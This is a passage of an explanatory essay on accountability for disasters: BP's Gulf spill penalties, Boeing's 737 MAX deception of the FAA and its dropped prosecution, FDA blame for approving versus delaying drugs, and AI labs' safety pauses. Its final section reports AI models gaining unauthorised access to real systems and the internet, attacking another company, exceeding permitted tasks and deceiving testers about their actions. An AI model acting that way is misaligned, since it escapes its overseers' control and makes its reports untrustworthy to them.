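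BP did not have to pay punitive damages. Judge Barbier thought its employees' conduct justified them, Courthouse News reported, but appeal court precedent barred him from imposing them on the company. BP had already settled with most private plaintiffs in March 2012, just before the trial was due to start, according to gCaptain's *BP Found Grossly Negligent In 2010 Gulf Oil Spill*.

Much of the $61.6 billion was for compensation and clean-up, not punishment. BP put the after-tax cost at $44 billion, so lower tax bills covered more than a quarter of the total. The ban on federal contracts was short. The Environmental Protection Agency lifted it after BP sued and then agreed to five years of outside monitoring, and BP was bidding for leases in the Gulf again within a week.

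### The people prosecutors charged

Prosecutors charged five people, and none of them went to prison. Vidrine and Kaluza were the only two charged over the blowout itself. They faced 23 counts, 22 of them for manslaughter. Half of those 22 relied on an old statute about negligence on ships. A judge dismissed that half in 2013 because he did not think the statute covered people who supervised drilling, and an appeal court agreed in 2015. BP had already pleaded guilty to 11 counts under the same statute. Prosecutors dropped the other manslaughter counts in December 2015, leaving each man with one misdemeanour pollution charge. Vidrine pleaded guilty and was sentenced to ten months' probation, 100 hours of community service and a payment of $50,000. Kaluza went to trial, and a jury acquitted him in February 2016.

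The other three cases concerned what people did after the blowout. David Rainey, a former BP vice-president, stood trial for obstructing Congress and lying to investigators about how fast the oil was escaping. The judge dismissed the first charge during the trial, and the jury acquitted him of the second in June 2015. Kurt Mix, a BP engineer, deleted text messages about the flow of oil. A jury convicted him of obstruction in 2013, but the judge ordered a new trial because of a juror's misconduct. Mix later pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received six months' probation. Anthony Badalamenti, a Halliburton manager, admitted telling others to destroy computer simulations of the cement job and received a year's probation.

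BP staff on shore made six of the nine decisions on the Commission's list, but prosecutors charged nobody over those six. They also did not charge Hafle, although Barbier had found him reckless in a civil case. A criminal conviction would have required proof beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than the civil one of more likely than not. BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, left in October 2010 with a year's salary and his pension.

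### A cap on damages that did not protect BP

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill. The Act makes the holder of an offshore lease strictly liable for a spill. The leaseholder must pay all clean-up costs, but the Act caps other damages, such as fishermen's lost income. The cap, which was $75 million in 2010, does not apply if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules caused the spill.

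BP waived the cap in 2010 and, under pressure from Obama, promised $20 billion for claims. It probably gave up little. The finding of gross negligence would have removed the cap anyway, and the cap never covered fines or Clean Water Act penalties. BP also needed the government's permission to keep drilling in the Gulf. Barbier later weakened the cap further by holding that an operator could lose its protection by breaking a rule that cement must prevent leaks. He had rejected that argument in 2012 because it came close to removing the cap for any spill. If his later view stands, an operator can expect little help from the cap after a blowout through failed cement.

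BP could pay because it was rich. An operator with assets of $500 million could have covered less than 1% of what BP paid. Federal rules required offshore operators to show that they could pay between $35 million and $150 million, depending on the size of the worst possible spill, and a federal trust fund could add at most $1 billion. Claimants would have turned to the operator's partners (Anadarko and MOEX owned 35% of Macondo) and to its contractors. BP had agreed to cover many of Transocean's and Halliburton's liabilities, but the same promise from a bankrupt operator would have been worth little. Fishermen, hotel owners and taxpayers would probably have borne much of the loss.

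A small firm that couldn't pay the full damages would also have had less reason to run the cement log. If the log cost $1.5 million, including the rig's time, BP should have run it as long as it reduced the chance of disaster by at least 1 in 41,000, because BP had $61.6 billion at stake. For a small firm with only $500 million to lose, the log would have had to reduce the chance by at least 1 in 333.

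But BP skipped the log too. Nobody in 2010 could have predicted a bill of $61.6 billion, but even a tenth of that would have justified running the log if it lowered the chance of a disaster by about 1 in 4,000. A larger liability would probably not have changed the decision, because BP's engineers did not expect a disaster and would not have paid for one themselves. The National Commission thought the men on the rig began the pressure test assuming the well could not be leaking, then looked for explanations until they convinced themselves it was not. BP had also been punished before, and one of its subsidiaries was still on probation for a 2005 refinery explosion that killed 15 people in Texas City.

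### What changed in the Gulf

BP changed after the disaster. Bob Dudley, who replaced Hayward, created a safety division that could intervene in operations, and put Mark Bly, who had led the investigation that left out the telephone call, in charge of it. Dudley also based bonuses for the last quarter of 2010 on safety alone. In July 2011 BP adopted stricter standards than the law required for its wells in the Gulf, including blowout preventers with two sets of blades able to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. Liability and the damage to BP's reputation probably help explain why it went beyond the law, but BP also wanted permission to start drilling again.

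The causes are even harder to separate for other companies. In July 2010 ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell committed $1 billion to equipment for capping a deepwater blowout. The government did not make access to such equipment a condition of drilling until that November. The companies may have acted because they had seen what BP was paying, but they also wanted the government to lift its temporary ban on deepwater drilling.

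Some changes clearly came from regulation. Before the blowout, no federal rule required a negative pressure test. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had taken less than 90 minutes to approve BP's plan to set a cement plug 3,300 feet below the seabed, though the normal limit was 1,000 feet. In October 2010 the Interior Department made the test compulsory for wells like Macondo and required operators to adopt safety management systems. These rules apply equally to operators too poor to pay damages. The department later split up the regulator, which had been collecting royalties from the same companies it policed.

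It is unclear how much safer drilling became. American waters usually have fewer than ten losses of well control a year, and the number depends partly on how much companies drill. The absence of another Macondo in the following decade is weak evidence of improvement. If one deepwater well in 3,000 led to a disaster and companies drilled 1,500 wells in a decade, there would be a 61% chance of no disaster in that decade even if safety had not improved. Smaller blowouts continued, including one in July 2013 that set fire to a rig working for Walter Oil & Gas, a small private company.

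BP's losses also did not drive small operators out of the Gulf. By 2015 LLOG, a private company from Louisiana, was drilling near Macondo, and in 2017 seabed equipment at one of its fields leaked about 16,000 barrels of oil. Congress considered raising or abolishing the cap on damages in 2010 but did neither, and inflation adjustments had raised it only to about $168 million by 2023. Fieldwood Energy, another Gulf operator, went bankrupt in 2018 and again in 2020, leaving former owners to pay for removing some of its old wells and platforms. In 2024 the Biden administration required financially weaker companies to provide an estimated $6.9 billion in new guarantees for such work. The second Trump administration announced in 2025 that it would loosen the requirement.

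The rules on well control also changed from one administration to the next. The Obama administration's rule of April 2016 required two sets of cutting blades on blowout preventers in deep water, stricter inspections, and onshore monitoring of difficult wells. The first Trump administration revised 68 of the rule's 342 provisions in May 2019, relaxing requirements that included monitoring and outside checks. In August 2023 the Biden administration tightened some of the rules again, including the deadline for investigating equipment failures.

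The effect of regulation is hard to isolate by comparing incidents before and after each revision, even though liability hardly changed over those years. Most of the provisions stayed the same, the pandemic cut drilling soon after the 2019 revision, and there are too few serious blowouts to compare.

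## Boeing 737 MAX: a criminal case that ended without a conviction

BP pleaded guilty within three years of the *Deepwater Horizon* blowout. Boeing admitted in January 2021 to facts that amounted to a federal crime, but neither the company nor anyone who worked for it has been convicted over the 737 MAX.

The crime concerned the 737 MAX airliner. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor caused the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

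### What Boeing told the regulator

Boeing began developing the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines made its nose pitch up in sharp high-speed turns. Airliners do not make such turns in normal service, but they must handle them safely to be certified. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved part of the tail to bring the nose back down.

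At the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), one group decided whether the plane was airworthy and another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much training pilots needed. Boeing wanted the Aircraft Evaluation Group to require nothing above "Level B" training, which pilots could finish on a tablet in a few hours. A "Level D" requirement would have meant sessions in a full-flight simulator and made the MAX less attractive to airlines already flying older 737s.

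In June 2015, Boeing staff told the training group that MCAS could operate only in the high-speed turn. Boeing then extended MCAS to nearly the whole speed range, including the low speeds around take-off and landing. It told the airworthiness group about the change but not the training group, which provisionally chose Level B in August 2016. Boeing admitted these facts in a statement attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025).

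That November, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. Neither man corrected the mistake. A week later the chief pilot asked the training group to delete MCAS from its report, saying it operated outside normal flight. The report, published in July 2017, specified Level B training and did not mention MCAS. The airlines' manuals omitted it too.

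The chief pilot was Mark Forkner, whom a jury later acquitted. Boeing's admissions do not bind him, but he himself wrote in 2014 that if Boeing lost Level B, the blame for costing it tens of millions of dollars would fall "squarely on my shoulders." Boeing's employees had more immediate reason to fear their managers than a prosecutor.

The messages gave prosecutors unusually direct evidence of what two pilots knew, but much less evidence about the people who had expanded MCAS or made Level B a design goal. Boeing admitted to a conspiracy involving only the two pilots. Boeing's lawyers gave the messages to the Justice Department in February 2019, before the second crash, but the FAA did not receive them until October.

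### The 132 days between the crashes

The deaths on Flight 610 were irreversible, but airlines continued to fly the MAX, and Boeing and the FAA could have stopped them at any time. In November 2018 both reminded pilots of an existing procedure to follow if the stabilizer on the plane's tail moved by itself. In December an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

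According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, an internal Boeing review had found that MCAS was a safety issue that needed fixing. That November, Boeing nevertheless said publicly that the MAX was as safe as any airplane that had ever flown. The second pilot, who had by then succeeded Forkner, told the FAA's training group that he had not known about the expansion of MCAS. He also caused Boeing to give the group a misleading presentation about why MCAS was missing from the report.

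The United States grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, and it did not fly there again for 20 months. If the FAA had grounded it in December, the 157 people on Flight 302 would have lived. Someone with the power to stop the flights only had to be willing to act on an estimate, without proof of who had lied. A company that runs a hosted AI model is in a similar position, because it decides each day to leave the model running, and a quick review could change that decision.

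### From confession to dismissal

On 7 January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States and signed a deferred prosecution agreement with the company. Prosecutors promised to drop the charge if Boeing complied with the agreement's terms for three years. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion to airlines, $500 million to victims' families and a $243.6 million penalty to the government.

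The penalty equalled what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. Prosecutors later doubled it to $487.2 million, which they called the legal maximum. A company that weighed only that fine against the savings would still have expected to gain from the deception if it thought its chance of punishment was below 50%. The families' lawyers argued that the law allowed a fine based on losses rather than savings, and in 2024 they asked for up to $24.8 billion. The grounding probably frightened Boeing more than either sum, since it cost the company roughly $20 billion.

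On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year term of Boeing's 2021 agreement with the Justice Department ended, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Workers at the factory had left out the bolts that held the plug, and Boeing could not find a record of who had removed them. In May the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to extend its anti-fraud programme to its factories. Boeing had received hundreds of reports that workers were wrongly stamping jobs as complete, and workers on another model, the 787, had stamped steps they had not finished.

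Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor in Texas rejected the plea that December. One reason was that Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of an independent monitor. Another, according to Value the Markets' *Justice Department reaches deal to allow Boeing to avoid prosecution*, was that diversity policies might make race a factor in that choice. O'Connor set a trial for 23 June 2025.

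The Justice Department and Boeing signed a non-prosecution agreement on 29 May 2025, so the trial never took place. Under such an agreement, prosecutors promise not to pursue a case, usually before they have filed a charge. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a business-friendly legal group, called it the best outcome a corporate target can get, short of prosecutors declining the case. Boeing would pay a further $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to the families, and spend at least $455 million on its own compliance, quality and safety programmes, counting anything it had spent since July 2024. Only about a fifth of the advertised $1.1 billion total was punishment.

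The rejected plea deal had included the same penalty and compliance spending. The new deal guaranteed the families more money, but it dropped the conviction, the probation and the independent monitor. Boeing would instead hire a compliance consultant of its choice, who would report to the department. O'Connor had rejected the only deal that would have produced a conviction, and its replacement was weaker on the point he had objected to.

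The judge dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. In his opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (2025), he agreed with the families that the deal did not hold Boeing accountable enough to keep passengers safe. He also called the government's claim that it might lose at trial unserious, because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession. But precedent allowed him to refuse the dismissal only if prosecutors had acted in bad faith, for example by taking a bribe. Refusing might also have achieved little, since the Justice Department had promised not to prosecute Boeing even if he did not dismiss the charge.

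Some of the families appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court above O'Connor, and lost on 31 March 2026. The court held that prosecutors had consulted them adequately about the 2025 deal and that it had no power to review the dismissal. It called their complaint about the 2021 deal moot because Boeing's breach had already ended that deal. Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, objected in Reason's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* that the same court had called the complaint premature in 2023. The court refused to rehear the case on 22 May and closed the appeal by issuing its mandate on 18 June, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

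### Why the threat of conviction faded

A convicted company can lose the right to bid for federal contracts, which bring in more than a third of Boeing's revenue. The government also depends on Boeing for tankers, fighters and the president's aircraft, so it would have faced the commitment problem if it had tried to impose a long ban. Agencies can make exceptions, and probably would have. But fear of losing a supplier cannot fully explain the outcome, because the Justice Department had been ready to accept a guilty plea ten months earlier.

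The department pointed to the risk of an acquittal, since a jury had already cleared Forkner. O'Connor thought this was a poor comparison, because Forkner's main defence had been that he was a scapegoat for Boeing's corporate culture, which was what the case against Boeing was about. In May 2026 a Seattle jury rejected a $250 million claim by the Polish airline LOT, which had accused Boeing of fraud over the MAX (Khaleej Times, *US jury finds Boeing not guilty in 737 MAX grounding lawsuit*, 2026). That verdict gives the department slightly more support, since civil claims are easier to prove than crimes. But LOT was claiming for its own losses, while prosecutors had to prove that Boeing had deceived the FAA, and they had a confession to that.

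Politics may also have mattered. Prosecutors negotiated the plea under President Biden and the non-prosecution agreement under President Trump. The outline of the new deal emerged on 12 May 2025, the date of a new Justice Department memorandum on corporate monitors. Prosecutors later cited that memorandum to explain why Boeing did not need a monitor. But prosecutors had treated Boeing leniently before 2025. The first agreement, which also had no independent monitor, dates from the last two weeks of Trump's first term, and Biden's prosecutors had talked to the families about a non-prosecution agreement in May 2024.

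The victims' families could do little to stop this, because the Crime Victims' Rights Act entitles victims to confer with prosecutors but not to veto a deal. Prosecutors made the 2021 deal without conferring with the families. O'Connor ruled in 2022 that this broke the law, but he later concluded that he could offer no remedy. The courts did not resolve the families' objections until more than seven years after the second crash.

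In its *Government Status Report and Consent Motion to Continue the Motions in Limine* (2025), the Justice Department argued that the deal would bring money and safety improvements immediately, whereas a trial might have brought neither. It also said a monitor was less necessary because the FAA had stationed full-time inspectors in Boeing's main factories after the door-plug failure. The families of more than 110 victims supported the deal, wanted some settlement before trial, or did not object. One relative wrote that his grief returned every time the case was discussed in court. A lawyer for the families of 49 victims reported that 47 of them reluctantly approved because they wanted finality, certainty and some restitution. According to WTOP, Boeing's lawyer, Paul Clement, told the appeals court that more than 60 families had actively supported the deal and that the company had taken "extraordinary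 steps" to improve.

Yamat and Stengle (2025) reported in *Boeing won't face a criminal conspiracy charge* that nearly 100 families opposed the deal. Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law in the second crash, saw no meaningful accountability without a trial. The deal served those who wanted the case to end. If the department calculated the maximum fine correctly, a conviction would not have raised it. But a conviction would have formally condemned Boeing, and a trial might have shown who besides the two pilots knew about MCAS.

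### What individuals paid

A grand jury indicted Forkner in October 2021, and a Texas jury acquitted him of four counts of wire fraud in March 2022. Prosecutors charged no other individual, neither his colleague nor anyone more senior.

Boeing's board dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019. He received no severance and forfeited stock worth about $14.6 million, but he left with stock and pension benefits worth about $62 million. In 2022 the SEC accused him and Boeing of misleading investors about the MAX's safety after the crashes. He paid $1 million to settle, less than 2% of the $62 million. Neither he nor Boeing admitted or denied the findings.

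Shareholders sued the directors in Delaware, where Boeing was incorporated. Under a doctrine named after the 1996 *Caremark* case, directors are liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's main risks, or if they knowingly ignore the system's warnings. Such claims rarely survive a motion to dismiss because bad faith is hard to prove, but this one did in September 2021. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn found it plausible that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for safety, did not regularly discuss safety, and treated the Lion Air crash as a public-relations problem. The shareholders had built much of their case on Boeing's board records, using the absence of safety discussions as evidence.

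The directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Their insurers paid, and the money went to Boeing because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety.

| Who faced the sanction | What it was | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | $487.2 million in criminal penalties, agreed in 2021 and 2025 | Boeing |
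| Boeing | $1.77 billion for airlines, agreed in 2021 | Boeing |
| Boeing | $944.5 million for victims' families, agreed in 2021 and 2025 | Boeing |
| Boeing | $200 million SEC penalty, 2022 | Boeing |
| Dennis Muilenburg | $1 million SEC penalty, 2022 | Muilenburg |
| The directors | $237.5 million Delaware settlement, approved in 2022 | Their insurers |
| Mark Forkner | Criminal trial, 2022 | Nobody, as the jury acquitted him |

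A director who expects an insurer to pay the damages has little financial reason to fear them. The lawsuit still took up the directors' time and hurt their reputations. It also gave other boards a reason to put safety on the agenda and record the discussion in the minutes, though this might improve their records more than it improves safety.

Most of the victims' families settled with Boeing confidentially. Three claims over the Ethiopian crash reached a verdict, with awards of $28.45 million in November 2025, $49.5 million in May 2026 and $29 million in August 2026. Two more were still open after the August verdict, according to Swissinfo's *Boeing muss nach 737-MAX-Absturz Opferfamilie 29 Millionen zahlen*. The trials added little to the public record of who decided what, because the juries only had to set the amounts. Boeing had accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in 2021, and in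 return the families had given up punitive damages. Matt Ryan's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (AVweb, 2026) reported that payments from the $444.5 million fund, about $1.3 million per victim, were only about to begin in September 2026.

### The certification law of 2020

Congress acted faster than the courts, passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input. Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, so the Act also gave the FAA a say in choosing them and made it illegal for managers to put undue pressure on them. If these rules had applied in 2016, it would have been much harder to leave the expansion of MCAS out of the training decision.

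The door-plug failure of 2024 is weak evidence against the Act, because the fault was in how Boeing built the plane, and the Act dealt mainly with how the FAA approves designs. The Act also required planes certified after December 2022 to have a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. But two new versions of the MAX were not going to be certified in time, so Congress exempted them that month, on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements.

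## Drug approval and AI pauses: blame for acting and blame for waiting

When the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash, it made a release error, meaning it went ahead when it should have waited. A delay error is waiting when one should have gone ahead. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, can make both, but people blame it more for release errors. Doctors can name the patients who suffered from a dangerous drug the FDA approved, but when it holds back a good drug, patients die of the disease they already had, and nobody can say which of them the drug would have saved. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to wait, even when waiting kills more people.

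### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The law gave the FDA 60 days to object. Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency a month earlier, thought the evidence of safety was too weak and sent the application back as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She kept doing this for more than a year, while the company complained to her superiors. In November 1961 German doctors linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and the company withdrew its application the following March. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA found only 17 cases in the United States, where the company had been allowed to give doctors the drug for experimental use.

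President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August 1962. She had not foreseen the birth defects when she first objected, because she was worried about poor data and possible nerve damage. But the disaster had happened in other countries, so people could see what her delay had prevented.

That October, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Companies now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA no longer had to decide within 180 days. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) points out in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that the FDA had not needed either change to stop thalidomide. Senator Estes Kefauver had been campaigning against overpriced drugs of doubtful value, but Peltzman doubts that Congress would have acted without the scandal.

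### Counting the cost of waiting

Peltzman tried to measure how much the new law harmed patients. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year as drugs from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To find out whether something else explained the fall, he built a statistical model of the years before the law, using drug sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962 if the law had not changed. He therefore attributed the whole fall to the new law.

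He then estimated the value of the missing drugs as consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they actually paid. One year's new drugs from before the law were worth $491 million over their lifetime, compared with $82 million for one year's drugs from after it. That is a loss of roughly $400 million a year, or $330 million if a drug stays useful for only 15 years. By comparison, he found that buyers had wasted only about $0.4 million on ineffective new drugs in the drugs' first year on the market. He warned readers to treat the estimates as orders of magnitude.

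Economists soon argued about Peltzman's method, including Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins (1975) in a comment in the same journal. Peltzman inferred a drug's value from its sales, assuming that doctors and patients learn within about four years whether it works. They may not, because many patients recover anyway and credit the drug. When the FDA finished reviewing the drugs it had approved before 1962, it judged about 1,050 of some 3,440 products ineffective. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that little was wasted on ineffective drugs, though many of these products were combinations of older drugs, which Peltzman's main estimate left out. The model also rests on only 15 years of data, and the 1973 article leaves out drug safety, so it does not count the benefit of any second thalidomide disaster the law prevented.

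Peltzman checked his results against the choices of experts, including hospitals. In their first year, new drugs introduced before the law made up 14% of sales outside hospitals but under 6% in hospitals. Three years later the hospital share had doubled to almost 12%, so the low initial share probably didn't mean that hospitals had spotted useless drugs. Peltzman suggested that hospitals had been cautious because one wrong decision would affect many patients and attract publicity. If so, fear of visible mistakes delays good drugs even without a regulator.

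Critics of delay found it hard to make people care. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) described Peltzman's losses as sickness and death that the withheld drugs could have prevented, but his figures were in dollars and identified no patients. A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website calls the policy world's reception of such studies "exceedingly chilly".

### When the people waiting had names

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA's power depends on how Congress, doctors, companies and patients see it, and that its officials work to protect that image. Approving a drug that turns out to be dangerous does lasting damage to the agency's reputation, because withdrawing the drug means admitting the mistake in public. The agency can end a delay at any time without such an admission. On this account, the FDA leans towards waiting, but would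 move faster if people could make the delay itself damage its reputation.

AIDS activists did that in October 1988, when more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, some carrying cardboard gravestones that blamed the agency for deaths. They knew which drugs they were waiting for, and many knew they would die soon without treatment. Days later the FDA issued rules to speed up drugs for life-threatening diseases. In 1992 it began approving some drugs on early signs of benefit, such as a change in a blood test, before companies had shown that patients lived longer.

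Congress also made delay easier to see. Under a 1992 law, companies pay fees towards the cost of reviews, and in return the FDA commits to deadlines. GAO later found that the typical review of a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001, while the share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons stayed at around 3%. But Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed their data. If Carpenter is right, the deadlines replaced some delay errors with release errors that don't show up in the average withdrawal rate.

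### Ten days without a vaccine

In 2020 almost everyone was waiting for a covid vaccine, and the FDA moved quickly. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later economic study, concludes that the benefits of accelerated approval far exceeded its costs. In spring 2021 the FDA had to decide whether to pause a vaccine already in use.

On 13 April 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six recipients developed rare blood clots in the brain (Shay, Gee and colleagues, 2021, *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*). The agencies lifted the pause on 23 April. By then, doctors had confirmed 15 clotting cases among about 8 million doses, according to *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*. The rate was 7 per million doses for women aged 18 to 49 and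 0.9 per million for older women, with no cases among men. At the average rate and the pace of vaccination before the pause, stopping for ten days prevented about four cases.

CDC's modellers estimated that resuming the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for all adults would prevent between 600 and 1,400 covid deaths over six months and cause a few dozen clotting cases. Stopping for good would therefore have been a serious delay error. A ten-day pause did far less harm, particularly because most Americans could get a Pfizer or Moderna vaccine instead. The pause also gave officials time to warn doctors that the usual treatment for clots could make these clots worse. That December the government's advisers recommended the other two vaccines over Johnson & Johnson's, a change that Oliver, Wallace and colleagues (2022) describe in *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*.

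The pause was probably defensible, but there was much better evidence of the harm it might prevent than of the harm it might cause. Physicians examined each of the 15 clotting cases, while nobody could have assembled the records of people who caught covid because their appointments were cancelled.

### Omission bias

Psychologists have looked for the same inequality in individual choices. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from an action as worse than equal or greater harm from doing nothing. In an experiment Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron published in 1990, participants imagined a disease that would kill 10 of every 10,000 unvaccinated children. A vaccine would prevent the disease but could also kill, and participants said whether they would vaccinate their child at each risk from 0 to 10 deaths per 10,000. Anyone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any risk below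 10 per 10,000. According to *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, many people refused the vaccine at lower risks, and later experiments found the same.

Answers about imaginary diseases may not predict behaviour, so DiBonaventura and Chapman compared them with real choices in a study that *Nudging Immunity* describes. They offered adults an imaginary vaccine against a disease they had a 10% chance of catching. A substantial proportion refused even when the vaccine's own risk of causing the disease was 9% or lower, and these people were also less likely to get a free flu vaccination.

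Other results are less clear. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued in 2003 that the format of the questions had exaggerated the bias. When they changed the format, they found little sign of a general reluctance to vaccinate. The outcome that people expected to regret more predicted their choices. *Messaging to Reduce Booster Hesitancy among the Fully Vaccinated*, a 2024 survey, similarly found that people who wanted a covid booster as soon as possible were much more likely than others to expect greater regret from skipping it and falling ill. *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall* tested instead whether the bias distorts how people take in and remember information about vaccines, and found that it did not. So omission bias seems to affect some people in some settings, but it does not always favour waiting.

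Omission bias may also be small. Someone who refuses a 9% risk from a vaccine to avoid a 10% risk from a disease could be giving the vaccine's harm only about 11% more weight. Someone who accepts no more than 5 deaths in 10,000 from a vaccine, when the disease kills 10 in 10,000, gives the vaccine's harm twice the weight. The FDA's problem probably has more to do with which deaths the public notices. If the public notices every death from a bad approval but only one in nine deaths from delay, the agency will face nine times as much blame per death for approving as for delaying, even if nobody has an omission bias.

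### How unequal blame changes the decision

The effect on a decision can be worked out with a little algebra. Let *p* be the chance that a release would cause harm *H*. If the release would have been harmless, which has a chance of 1 − *p*, waiting loses a benefit *B*. Let *a* be the blame that follows each unit of harm from acting, and *d* the blame for each unit of benefit lost through delay. The decider expects blame of *a* × *p* × *H* for releasing and *d* × (1 − *p*) × *B* for waiting. If she wants only to minimise blame, she releases when the first is smaller than the second, which means:

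*p* < *dB* / (*aH* + *dB*)

Suppose *H* and *B* are equal. If both errors bring equal blame, she releases whenever the chance of harm is below 50%, which also minimises the expected loss. If the blame for acting is nine times the blame for waiting, she releases only when the chance of harm is below 10%.

Suppose 1,000 lives are at stake on each side and the chance of harm is 30%. Releasing would lead to 300 deaths on average, and waiting to 700. The official with the 10% threshold waits, so on average 400 more people die than if she had released. A heavier sanction for release errors would make this worse. Deterrence improves decisions only if the sanctions for the two errors are roughly in proportion to the harm each error does.

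For a frontier AI model, *H* may be much larger than *B*, which would lower the threshold even when blame is equal. The table uses invented ratios.

| Blame for acting against blame for waiting | Threshold if *H* = *B* | Threshold if *H* = 10*B* |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 9.1% |
| 1 to 4 | 80% | 28.6% |

A company in the bottom row would release a model with a 25% chance of causing harm ten times greater than its benefits. A company's row depends on who blames it and for what.

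### The pause pledge and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI). Version 3.0 removed that pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace" (Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments.

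The company's argument has some merit, because a pause prevents only the harm that rivals would not cause anyway. If 80% of *H* would happen regardless, because another company is about to release a similar model, only the remaining fifth counts. With *H* equal to *B* and equal blame, the threshold for pausing rises from 50% to 83%. But every laboratory can reason this way, and if they all do, none pauses, although a joint pause might prevent most of the harm.

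OpenAI paused some of its work that August. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached its "critical" level for cybersecurity, at which a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. It suspended work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model gets rewards for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It acknowledged that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

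These steps followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had also promised to pause development if a model reached the critical level. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. The promise may have helped by making it more embarrassing to carry on. But Anthropic paused some work even though it had dropped its own pledge. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that, after its models gained unauthorised access to real systems, Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and suspended riskier reinforcement learning on them for several weeks. The two companies' behaviour is therefore weak evidence on whether a pledge matters for a short pause, and neither has tried a long one.

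In September a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October and told the public on 23 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

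### Whom the public and the market blame

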